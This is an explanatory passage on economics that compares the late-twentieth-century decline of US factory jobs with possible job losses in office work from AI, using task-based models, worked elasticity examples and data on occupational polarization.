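# Job losses from automating office work, compared with the earlier loss of factory jobs

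## What is being compared: factory jobs then, office jobs now

Job loss from the automation of office work is the possible decline of clerical, administrative and professional employment as software takes over tasks that people now do at a desk. Interest in the question has revived with machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Economists and journalists often compare this prospect with the long fall in factory employment in the United States and other rich countries. American manufacturers had about eight million fewer people on their payrolls in 2010 than in 1979, and many of the lost jobs had paid middling wages to people who never went to college. The comparison raises the question of whether AI could do to middle-paid office work what machines and imports did to middle-paid factory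 work.

### The factory record

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month, and its count of manufacturing jobs goes back to 1939. The count peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979, then fell to about 17.3 million in 2000 and 11.5 million in early 2010. The latest figure, for November 2026, is about 12.7 million. This adds November's gain of 13,000 jobs (Smith, 2026, *November Jobs Report*) to October's count of 12,681,000 (National Association of Manufacturers, *Facts About Manufacturing*).

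| Month | Manufacturing jobs (millions) | Point in the record |
|---|---|---|
| June 1979 | 19.6 | All-time peak |
| December 1982 | 16.7 | Low after the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 |
| March 1989 | 18.1 | High point of the recovery |
| July 1993 | 16.7 | Low after the recession of 1990–91 |
| April 1998 | 17.6 | High point of the recovery |
| February 2004 | 14.3 | Low after the recession of 2001 |
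| February 2010 | 11.5 | Low after the recession of 2007–09 |
| November 2026 | 12.7 | Latest figure |

Factory employment fell in steps. Before 1979, factories cut workers in each recession and took them back in the recovery. After 1979, employment dropped in each of five recessions and never fully regained its earlier level. The recoveries also got weaker. Manufacturers regained about half of the early-1980s loss by 1989, but after the low of February 2004 they added only 66,000 jobs in six months before employment began to fall again, well ahead of the next recession.

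Factory employment fell just 12 percent from 1979 to 2000, according to RealClearPolicy's *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018). It then fell by a third in ten years. An observer in 1995 would have seen a mild decline with some bad years, so a few years without large office job losses are weak evidence either way about whether such losses will come later.

"Decline" can also mean a falling share of jobs, which can happen without any job losses. Excluding the war years, manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs peaked at 32 percent in May 1953 and fell to 8 percent by 2017. The number of factory jobs kept growing for 26 years after that peak, but jobs in the rest of the economy grew faster.

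The number of factory jobs fell because machines let fewer people make the same goods and because imports took customers away from American plants. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports grew by about 30 percent a year until 2006 (Rogelberg 2026, *‘The gains will be substantial’*). The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson gave the name "China shock" to the rapid rise of Chinese imports and the damage it did to competing producers. Economists still dispute how much of the job loss came from trade and how much from robots. Even so, manufacturing's real value added (what it produces, less what it buys in, after inflation) rose by about 50 percent between 2001 and 2024.

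The "factory jobs" in the statistics include many office jobs, because the series covers everyone on a manufacturer's payroll. For April 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 12.6 million manufacturing employees, of whom only 8.8 million were production and nonsupervisory workers. If a car maker replaces a staff accountant with an outside accounting firm, the series drops by one although the work goes on. The Congressional Research Service found in *Job Creation in the Manufacturing Revival* that a declining proportion of manufacturing workers take part in physical production, while more of them do managerial and professional work.

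The same point makes the recent rise in manufacturing jobs less impressive. The official count has risen by a little over 110,000 since December 2025, but *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (Chinn, 2026) points out that the payroll company ADP's separate series is essentially flat, and that blue-collar employment has recovered very little even in the official numbers.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

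A task is a unit of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation is technology that lets machines or software do tasks that people did before. When a task moves from a worker to a machine, economists call this task displacement, which is distinct from job loss.

Suppose a firm has four accounts clerks, who each check invoices, chase late payers, answer suppliers and close the monthly books, and it buys software that checks the invoices. It might dismiss one clerk, who becomes a displaced worker, meaning someone who lost a job because the employer closed, shrank or abolished the post. It might instead wait until one clerk retires and not hire a replacement, in which case employment falls but nobody is displaced. Lower costs might bring in enough customers to keep all four busy. Or the jobs might remain but pay less, because the remaining work takes less skill.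 In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) emphasize this last kind of change, in the value of workers' expertise, and expect that value to rise in some cases and fall in others.

Employment totals hide most hiring and job loss. In January 2026 American manufacturers hired about 313,000 people and about 297,000 left or were let go, so the total hardly changed. Across the whole economy, employers end roughly 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures even outside recessions, according to *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG). Most of those workers find other jobs, and the national unemployment rate stays low. The change in total employment is therefore a poor measure of how many people lost their jobs, even when the total is steady.

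Knowledge work, also called office and professional work, is paid work that consists mainly of handling information. Routine work is found in both factories and offices, and consists of tasks that follow explicit rules. These tasks can be manual, like fitting the same part all day, or clerical, like copying figures from a form into a ledger. Older computers and industrial machines could take over routine tasks because a programmer or engineer could write the rules down. Programs that learn from examples don't need written rules, which is why they can now draft a letter or summarise a contract, and why people with professional jobs have started to worry.

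Offices have been through automation before. In *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, the MIT economist Autor tells Gardels that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but almost nobody talks about a clerical shock because "there is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear."

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's, industry's or place's work a technology or a trade shock could affect. For the China shock, EIG measured the rise in Chinese imports as a share of each industry's output and assigned that figure to the industry's workers. For AI, it used a method from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes, then calculated the share of each occupation's tasks for which it could.

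The first score measures imports that had actually arrived, while the second measures what software could do, whether or not any employer uses it. EIG acknowledges that researchers know the workers most exposed to Chinese imports ran a serious risk of losing their jobs, but nobody yet knows what share of a job's tasks AI has to take over before the job is in danger.

### Which middle class

Talk of a vanishing middle class usually runs together three different things.

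Middle-paid occupations are the middle third of all occupations ranked by pay. When their share of employment falls while the shares of low-paid and high-paid occupations rise, economists call it hollowing out, or job polarization. The middle group included large numbers of factory operatives, secretaries and bookkeepers.

Whether a household is middle-income depends on its total income and how many people live on it. Two cleaners who share a flat may have a middle income between them, while a middle-paid clerk who supports a family of five may not. So the share of middle-paid jobs can fall without the share of middle-income households falling as much.

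When people mourn the factories, most are probably thinking of secure jobs open to people without degrees. Manufacturing still compares well on average pay and benefits. NAM, a trade association that represents manufacturers, puts average pay and benefits in the industry at $112,261 in 2025, against $94,347 for all private nonfarm workers. It also says that 94 percent of manufacturing employees qualify for health insurance at work, against 80 percent across all firms. But those pay averages include engineers and managers. The Congressional Research Service found that the wages of production and nonsupervisory workers in manufacturing have fallen relative to those of similar workers elsewhere, and that the industry's lead in benefits has shrunk too.

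Nearly all the research on automation measures the first of these, middle-paid occupations, because surveys record people's jobs and earnings. This is a reasonable stand-in, with one serious weakness for this comparison. A paralegal and a machinist may rank the same in pay, but the paralegal more often needed a degree. If AI reduces the number of middle-paid office jobs, the people who lose them may have quite different job options from those machinists had in 1980.

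### How researchers isolate an effect

Many studies of both factory and office jobs use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose a town with a furniture factory had 10,000 jobs before cheap imports arrived and 9,000 afterwards, a fall of 10 percent. Over the same years, jobs in a similar town with no factory rose 5 percent, from 10,000 to 10,500. The estimated effect of the imports is the gap between the two changes, 15 percentage points, or 1,500 jobs in the furniture town. This is larger than the 1,000 jobs the town lost because, without the imports, it would presumably have grown as the other town did.

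This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers usually check whether they moved together in earlier years, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove that it holds for later ones. The groups can also affect each other. If laid-off furniture workers move to the second town and find work there, its job count rises and the gap between the towns overstates the harm. The method also misses any effect that is the same in both groups. This problem is worse for AI than it was for imports because AI can affect nearly all office occupations, so researchers often have to compare heavily exposed jobs with somewhat less exposed ones.

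### The two main positions

Some people expect office jobs to decline as factory jobs did. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* treats the factory decline as the closest historical precedent, with job losses that came in waves, false recoveries between them, and communities that never fully came back.

The other camp thinks the differences matter more than the similarities. EIG argues that the office workers most exposed to AI should find new work more easily than the factory workers did, because they have more schooling and higher pay, and live all over the country instead of in a few manufacturing towns.

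Views on whether AI resembles the China shock do not always correspond to optimism or pessimism about jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote on his blog that AI is following "the same playbook" as the China shock. He meant this as good news, because national unemployment stayed low after 2001 and cheap inputs made American firms more productive, and he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Autor rejects the parallel but still expects AI to displace workers. He argues that Chinese competition shut down entire industries in particular places, while AI will change the mix of tasks nearly everywhere without putting industries out of business. He adds that import competition hurt American firms as well as their workers, because the firms suddenly could not charge their old prices. AI lowers a firm's costs, so the firm may welcome it even where its workers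 lose out. That seems a reason to expect quicker adoption, which makes the differences less reassuring.

The national unemployment rate doesn't settle much either. Smith reported that it was 4.0 percent in November 2026, half a point lower than a year before, which fits EIG's description of the AI shock as still only potential. But by Slok's own account, the rate also stayed low while factories were losing workers. EIG concedes that its argument would fail in one case, a shock big and sudden enough to upend the labour market overnight, as some predictions of mass office job loss suppose. It thinks this is unlikely, partly because computing hardware takes time to build, and adds that comparing such a shock with the China shock, or any other past shock, would be pointless.

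## Theory: when automating tasks lowers or raises the demand for workers

When software takes over a task, the people who did it lose work. But what they helped produce also gets cheaper, and customers may buy enough more of it to create work again. Economists have built models to find out when each effect is larger. Most recent models assume that firms give each task to a person or a machine, depending on which costs less.

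### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, describe production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt, in their example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, marketing and transport. Firms assign each task to whichever kind of worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour costs $2 an invoice. If software can check one for 50 cents, the firm uses the software. A machine operator who earns $25 an hour and drills 50 holes an hour costs 50 cents a hole, so the firm keeps the operator if an automatic drill costs 60 cents a hole. It switches to the drill if the drill's cost falls below 50 cents or operators' pay rises above $30 an hour.

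What a group of workers earns then depends largely on how many tasks firms still give it. When technology changes, the model gives this equation for the group's pay, with every change in percent:

change in w = (1/λ) × change in y + ((λ − 1)/λ) × change in A − (1/λ) × D

The group's pay after inflation is w, the economy's total output is y, and D is the percentage of the group's tasks that machines take over, with important tasks counting for more. The term with D, called the displacement effect, always lowers pay. The productivity effect occurs when machines do tasks more cheaply, which raises output and the demand for every kind of worker, including those who have lost some of their tasks.

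A is how much the group gets done in an hour at the tasks it keeps. Satellite navigation raises drivers' A, while self-driving trucks raise their D. Lambda (λ) measures how readily producers use more of a task when it becomes cheaper. If λ is 1, a higher A affects the group's pay only through total output, because the price of the group's work falls as fast as the amount of it rises. If λ is below 1, the price falls faster than the amount rises, so better tools lower the group's pay relative to other people's.

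Suppose λ is 1, workers receive 60 percent of all income, and clerks receive 20 percent. Machines take over a tenth of the clerks' tasks and do them for about a quarter less. The model's other equations then imply that output rises by about 4.3 percent, before subtracting what firms pay for the machines. Clerks' pay falls by 5.7 percent (4.3 − 10), every other worker's pay rises by 4.3 percent, and average pay rises by 1 percent. For clerks' pay not to fall, the machines would have to do the tasks for less than a seventh of the old cost. Workers as a whole do worst when machines are only slightly less expensive than people, because clerks lose just as many tasks and there is almost no saving to share.

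For an economy with many industries, the equation gains a term for the growth or shrinkage of the industries where a group works. This term can be large for machine operators, who work mostly in manufacturing. Accounts clerks work in every industry, so a decline in one usually matters less to them. Imports can enter the equation in two places. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat offshoring, in which a firm moves a task abroad, exactly like automation, so it counts towards D. Imports of finished goods that take away a factory's customers fit more naturally in the industry term, and office AI has no obvious equivalent to such imports.

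Firms also create tasks that nobody did before. When factories bought computer-controlled machine tools, for instance, somebody had to program them. New tasks at which people have the advantage over machines bring labour back into production and always raise the demand for workers. The same two economists call this the reinstatement effect in an earlier paper, *Automation and New Tasks*. Automation alone always cuts labour's share of the value that firms add, even when it raises pay. The paper attributes slower US employment growth over recent decades partly to faster displacement, especially in factories, and partly to weaker reinstatement.

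The basic equation ignores competition between groups by assuming that only one group can do each task, so a displaced clerk can't apply for a receptionist's job and push down receptionists' pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo drop this assumption later in the paper and call the knock-on losses ripple effects. Their model also assumes a fixed supply of labour, all of which finds work, so automation can lower pay but can't cause unemployment.

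### Counting jobs in one service

To see how automation might change the number of jobs, suppose pay stays fixed and a company processes invoices for other firms. At first people do all the work, and each invoice costs 1 to process. AI then takes over 40 percent of the hours at a quarter of the labour cost. The remaining labour costs 0.6 per invoice and the AI costs 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the total cost falls to 0.7. If the price falls in proportion, customers pay 30 percent less.

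How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity stays constant at e, sales are multiplied by 0.7 to the power of −e, and employment by 0.6 times that.

With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 20 percent and employment falls by about 28 percent, to 0.72 of its old level (0.6 × 1.195). With an elasticity of 2, sales slightly more than double and employment rises by about 22 percent. The break-even elasticity, which leaves employment unchanged, is about 1.43 (the logarithm of 0.6 divided by the logarithm of 0.7).

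The price of the AI matters a great deal. In each row below, AI takes over the same 40 percent of the hours.

| Cost of AI relative to the labour it replaces | New unit cost | Jobs if elasticity is 0.5 | Jobs if elasticity is 2 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.60 | −23% | +67% | 1.00 |
| One quarter | 0.70 | −28% | +22% | 1.43 |
| One half | 0.80 | −33% | −6% | 2.29 |
| Nine tenths | 0.96 | −39% | −35% | 12.5 |

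Workers do better when the AI that automates their tasks is cheaper. In the Acemoglu–Restrepo equation, a machine that saves little money still displaces workers from the task, but it does less to raise demand for labor elsewhere.

The example assumes that the company passes the whole saving on to its customers. If it keeps all of it, the price and sales stay the same, and employment falls by the full 40 percent whatever the elasticity. If it passes on half, the price falls only to 0.85, and an elasticity of 2 gives a 17 percent loss of jobs instead of a 22 percent gain. Jobs also fall by 17 percent if the company passes on the whole saving but labour was only half its costs before automation.

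This last point is bad news for accounts clerks, most of whom work in firms that sell something else. Suppose a car maker's clerks account for 1 percent of the price of a car. Cutting the cost of their work by 30 percent lowers the price by 0.3 percent, too little for car buyers to notice, and the clerks lose nearly 40 percent of their jobs. More of those jobs would survive only if the lower cost led the firm to do more checking, say of every invoice instead of a sample. Machine operators' labour usually makes up a larger part of the price of what a factory sells, so automation on the shop floor is more likely to bring in customers.

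The example also assumes that people don't have to supervise the AI. If they spend a tenth of the original hours correcting its work, the unit cost is 0.8, and the job changes shrink to −22 percent and +9 percent. The elasticity also has to describe the whole industry, because one company that adopts AI early can take customers from its rivals and hire more people while the industry employs fewer.

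### When customers have enough

Elasticity can also change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used this to explain why textile mills, steelworks and car plants added workers for decades and then shed them as their machines steadily improved. In that model, the price falls in proportion to the labour needed per unit, so the break-even elasticity is exactly 1, as in the table's row for free AI.

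Bessen's explanation starts from the different uses people have for cloth. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, people can't afford most of these uses, so each price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, a further cut increases sales very little. During the nineteenth century, the hourly output of American cotton workers rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers.

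Bessen's rough estimate of the elasticity of demand for cotton falls from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it falls from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Better looms therefore created jobs for machine operators in 1850 but destroyed them in 1950. US mills weaving broad cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes most of the loss to technology and changing demand, and says imports added to it later.

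Where office services stand on this curve is partly guesswork. Bessen gives the encouraging example of software that searches legal documents for evidence, which spread while the number of paralegals grew. Many households and small firms go without legal or tax advice because of the price, so demand there may still be elastic. Bookkeeping looks closer to cotton in 1995, because a firm needs only one set of accounts, even if the price falls.

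Bessen rightly argues that faster technical change creates jobs faster as long as demand is elastic. But it also saturates demand sooner, which is partly why Bessen limits the forecast to ten or twenty years. Cotton took well over a century to reach saturation. If the price of an office service fell by 90% in a few years, employment in that service might grow only briefly before it fell.

### Which tasks the machine takes

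The effect of automating 40 percent of the hours also depends on which hours they are, as Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. In their model, a firm's demand for an occupation generally falls as the average exposure of its tasks to a technology rises, but demand is higher when that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. They show that an earlier version of the Acemoglu–Restrepo model produces the same two measures, so the result doesn't depend on one set of equations. Their data on firms fit both predictions.

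The reason is that workers can move their time to other tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over essentially everything an operator did, with software that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists spend the time saved on research and teaching, whereas the operators had no other tasks to move to.

The accounts clerk described above has four tasks, from checking invoices to closing the monthly books. Software that only checks invoices leaves the clerk three tasks that it can't do. Software that is fairly good at all four competes with the clerk on every task, and AI that can read, write and calculate looks more like the second kind. Many machine operators were in the same position as the telephone operators, because factories had already reduced their jobs to one or two operations. Even when automation is concentrated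 in one task, demand for clerks holds up only if there is more of the other work to do. If four clerks already chase every late payer, freeing a quarter of their time may mean that the firm needs only three.

The effect on workers also depends on whether automation removes the hard tasks or the easy ones. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work that computers later automated. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving that needs training. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and working out prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

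Autor and Thompson assume that a worker must be able to do every task left in a job, and that an expert can do a novice's tasks but not the reverse. The hardest remaining task therefore decides who can enter. Taking away simple tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, so pay rises and employment falls. Taking away expert tasks opens the job to more people, so employment rises and pay falls. These predictions are relative to the average occupation, and the two kinds of clerk fit them:

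| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980, inflation-adjusted | Hourly pay in 2018, inflation-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson scored tasks by how rare and specialised the words in their official descriptions were, then compared the task lists of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. Pay fell and employment grew in occupations that had lost expert tasks, while pay rose and employment fell in those that had lost simple tasks. Losing tasks of any kind also reduced employment, so changes in expertise don't fully explain the changes in employment.

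The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because the demand for bookkeeping had been largely met, as happened with cotton cloth. More productive clerks would then have meant fewer clerks, without any change in who was qualified. Autor and Thompson, whose model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, acknowledge this possibility in a footnote. They also write, in their essay for general readers, that this kind of automation "winnows out" less expert workers. Part of the 39 percent rise in average pay therefore comes from low-paid clerks leaving the occupation.

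When machines took over the cutting and left lathe operators only to load metal, operators whose skill lay in judging each cut were in the same position as the inventory clerk. Operators who learned to program the machines were more like the accounting clerk. AI may not affect today's accounts clerks the way earlier software did. If it takes over the difficult part of their job, such as working out why two ledgers disagree, the model implies that their pay would fall and the job would become easier to enter.

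### Tasks that are hard to separate

All of this assumes that a firm can separate a task from the rest of a job and give it to a machine. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines the cost of that separation in a model where a job has two tasks. If the firm can split off one task cheaply, the job is a weak bundle. AI then does that task alone and the worker's role narrows, which reduces demand for workers if demand for the product is inelastic enough. If splitting the tasks costs too much, the job is a strong bundle, and AI becomes a tool for a worker who still does the whole job.

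Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The task is not the job* gives three reasons why a job's tasks might stay bundled together. Customers' needs may be unpredictable, so a routine call can turn difficult halfway through. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. And when joint work goes wrong, it may be impossible to tell who was at fault, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for all of it.

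Garicano classes bookkeeping clerks as weak bundles and accountants, who sign audits and carry legal liability, as strong ones. Assembly-line jobs are among the weakest bundles, because engineers designed the line so that each step could be done separately. Some occupations, such as travel agents, include both weak and strong bundles. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and employment is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents plan expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

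Radiologists are the usual example of a strong bundle. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training them. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and radiologists are in short supply. The shortage is weaker evidence for the bundle's effect than it seems, because an ageing population also needs more scans, and that demand might have protected radiologists even without a strong bundle.

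*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb 2026) gives a different reason to expect less harm. In its model, the qualities of the tasks in a job multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the whole product. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a monthly financial report takes three tasks and a clerk does each at a quality of 0.8 out of 1. The report is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. If a machine takes over one task and also does it at 0.8, the clerk can spend the time saved on the other two. If that raises each of them to 0.9, the report is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.65, which is over a quarter more, and the clerk's pay can rise with it.

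Adding up the exposed tasks in a job will therefore overstate how many workers lose out when the tasks depend on each other in this way. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly, so a few calm years are less reassuring, although the model is otherwise somewhat encouraging for workers. Even if each clerk becomes more valuable, firms may employ fewer of them. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* examines whether the leftover work becomes a better job or just a smaller one that fewer people do. The outcome still depends partly on demand.

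How much of a job AI takes over also depends on the order of the steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, and does less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. For example, a clerk might open an invoice, match it to an order, enter it and schedule it for payment. If a person had to approve each of these steps before the next, most of the saving from automating them would disappear.

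A strong bundle may not protect workers in less expert roles. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, keeping a top job whole can eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, an accountant using AI might check invoices as part of doing the accounts, leaving the firm without a clerk. Similarly, one technician on a shop floor can run a row of machines that each used to have an operator.

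### If machines could do every task

As AI takes over more of a job, extra demand does less to preserve employment. In the invoice example, the break-even elasticity is 1.43 when AI takes 40 percent of the hours and 2.4 when it takes 95 percent at the same relative cost. At 100 percent, no elasticity is high enough, because machines also do all the work for the new customers.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to a whole economy at that limit. Restrepo assumes that computers with enough computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and moving goods are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that people value it but growth doesn't depend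 on it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and customer support as examples.

In this economy machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some alongside them. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only where their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. People's work always has some value, because it frees computing power for other uses, but nobody can earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Average pay ends up higher than before such machines existed, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero, because output keeps growing with computing power and pay doesn't.

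If replacing an hour of a clerk's work takes $3 of computing power, the clerk can't earn more than $3 an hour at it. The clerk does best by moving to whatever work they can do that would cost the most to automate. If handling awkward objects takes more computing power and energy than keeping a ledger, machine operators may be better paid than clerks, the reverse of what many people assume.

Restrepo gives no date. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. A billion brains at the low end would perform 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many as the computers. On those figures, labour's share could stay well above zero for a long time, though much depends on how efficiently AI uses computing power. The result also describes where pay eventually settles, and a clerk could fare very badly for twenty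 years before then.

### What the models can't settle

In the invoice example, the same AI at the same price can lead to anything from a 40 percent loss of jobs to a 22 percent gain, depending on how much of the saving reaches customers and how they respond. Researchers have to measure both for each service, which is why Bessen calls the response of demand to AI an empirical question.

Averages for an occupation also hide very different outcomes. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who are good at different tasks within the same occupation, and find that changes in a job's mix of tasks have large and uneven effects on earnings. When software takes over the arithmetic in a clerk's job, for example, clerks who are good at calming angry suppliers gain and those whose strength was arithmetic lose, but average earnings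 for all clerks could stay the same.

The models mostly compare the economy before a change with the economy after it, once everyone who wants work has found it. They don't show how long a 55-year-old machine operator looks for a job after the plant closes, or what the next job pays.

New tasks are the hardest part to predict because they don't exist yet. Bessen points out that past forecasts of mass unemployment consistently missed the big new uses of technology and the demand that came with them. Forecasts may well miss such changes again, but the workers who lose old tasks won't necessarily get the new ones.

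## Long-run data on occupations and pay

American censuses have recorded people's occupations since 1850 and their wages since 1940. Decades of these records should show whether machines took tasks from some workers and made others more valuable. In the 1990s most economists thought the records showed that new technology favoured educated workers over less educated ones. Many now think it mainly replaced people who followed set procedures, such as accounts clerks and machine operators, whatever their schooling.

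### The graduate pay premium

The pay advantage of American college graduates over people who stopped at high school shrank in the 1970s and grew quickly in the 1980s. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987*, explained both movements by treating this premium as a price that depends on supply and demand. Their central estimate, in percent a year, is:

change in premium = 3.3 − 0.71 × growth in the supply of graduates relative to high-school workers

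The college wage premium would have risen by 3.3 percent a year if the relative supply of graduates had not grown, because employers wanted more graduates every year. If relative supply grows by 5 percent a year, the premium falls by about a quarter of a percent a year. If supply growth slows to 3 percent, the premium rises by 1.2 percent a year. The supply of graduates grew unusually fast in the 1970s, when the baby boomers were leaving college, and more slowly afterwards, so the premium fell and then rose.

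Katz and Murphy had no measure of technology. Their 3.3 figure is only a time trend, but many economists attributed it to computers and called it skill-biased technical change, which raises the demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones.

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, objected that the rise in American wage inequality did not match the spread of computers. Most of the rise came in the early 1980s, when few offices had desktop computers, and inequality levelled off in the 1990s as computers became widespread. They gave more weight to the minimum wage. Congress left it at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by nearly half, so the lowest-paid workers fell behind.

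The levelling-off of US wage inequality is a good objection to the idea that computers steadily favour the educated. But *The Polarization of the US Labor Market* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2006) found that it combined two different trends. After the late 1980s, the gap between low-paid and middle-paid workers stopped growing, while the gap between middle-paid and high-paid workers kept widening. The minimum wage can explain much of the change at the bottom, but not the widening at the top, where hardly anyone earns close to the minimum. A theory in which technology always hurts the least educated most can't explain why low-paid workers stopped falling further behind middle-paid workers.

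### Why the middle shrank

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked for signs that computers had taken over routine tasks. They scored occupations using the US Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes what each job requires, and tracked the mix of tasks from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster moved further away from routine clerical and manual tasks and towards solving problems and dealing with people. Graduates did fewer routine tasks, and these shifts account for about 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998.

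Economists call this routine-biased change. Unlike the older theory, it predicts that middle-wage employment will shrink, because jobs such as bookkeeping and assembly pay middling wages and consist largely of following rules. Cleaners and care workers earn little, but nobody could write down rules for a machine to do their work.

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that four middle-paid groups in the United States (sales staff, office workers, production workers and operatives) together held 60 percent of jobs in 1979 and 46 percent in 2012. *Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) reports that the share of middle-paid jobs also fell in 16 western European countries.

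| Occupations in western Europe | Share of jobs, 1993 | Change by 2010 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 10.6% | −2.1 |
| Metal and machinery trades | 8.8% | −2.1 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 6.0% | −1.6 |
| Customer service clerks | 2.1% | +0.1 |
| All nine middle-paid occupations | 46.8% | −9.3 |
| Four lowest-paid occupations | 21.6% | +3.7 |
| Eight highest-paid occupations | 31.7% | +5.6 |

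Office clerks' share of jobs fell by about a fifth, and machine operators' share fell by a little over a quarter. Customer service clerks, whose work includes talking to people, kept their share. Goos and colleagues attribute much more of the pattern to technology replacing routine tasks than to firms moving work abroad.

American clerical jobs have fallen in number as well as in share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of occupations counted about 23 million office and administrative support jobs in 2000 and about 18.5 million in 2023, though changes in how the survey defines occupations make the comparison rough. The automation of office work has therefore eliminated roughly as many jobs this century as the decline of manufacturing, which has lost 4.6 million since 2000. The clerical loss was proportionally smaller, because clerical work employed more people to begin with. It was also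 more gradual, whereas manufacturing's losses were concentrated in a single decade.

Autor and Dorn found in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013) that low-paid service occupations such as cleaning, catering and care rose from 12.9 percent of the hours worked by Americans without a college education in 1980 to 19.8 percent in 2005. They argue that computers pushed people out of routine work, and that those without degrees mostly moved into services that machines couldn't provide. This is a poor outcome for a former machine operator, who nevertheless remains employed.

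*Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) found that American employment has stopped polarizing. Middle-paid occupations have continued to decline, but in recent years low-paid occupations have declined too, while high-paid ones have grown. Jobs in science, engineering and computing rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, while retail sales jobs fell by a quarter in a decade. If this change lasts, the outlook for displaced clerks is worse than it was for displaced factory operators in the 1980s, because low-paid jobs are no longer growing. The jobs now growing are professional ones, which many clerks couldn't easily enter and which AI also threatens.

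Deming and colleagues also found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880. The decline of farm work changed that mix far more than computers have.

### Automation and the pay of 500 groups

Falling job shares don't show what happened to pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) tested their task model on wages. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age and ethnic background, and compared each group's wage growth since 1980 with the share of its tasks that machines had taken over.

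Nobody records that share, so they estimated it. According to the supplement to their paper, they calculated a group's task displacement by multiplying three numbers for each industry and adding up the results. The three numbers are the share of the group's pay that comes from the industry, how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs, and the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's value. In some versions they used only the part of that fall they could trace to automation.

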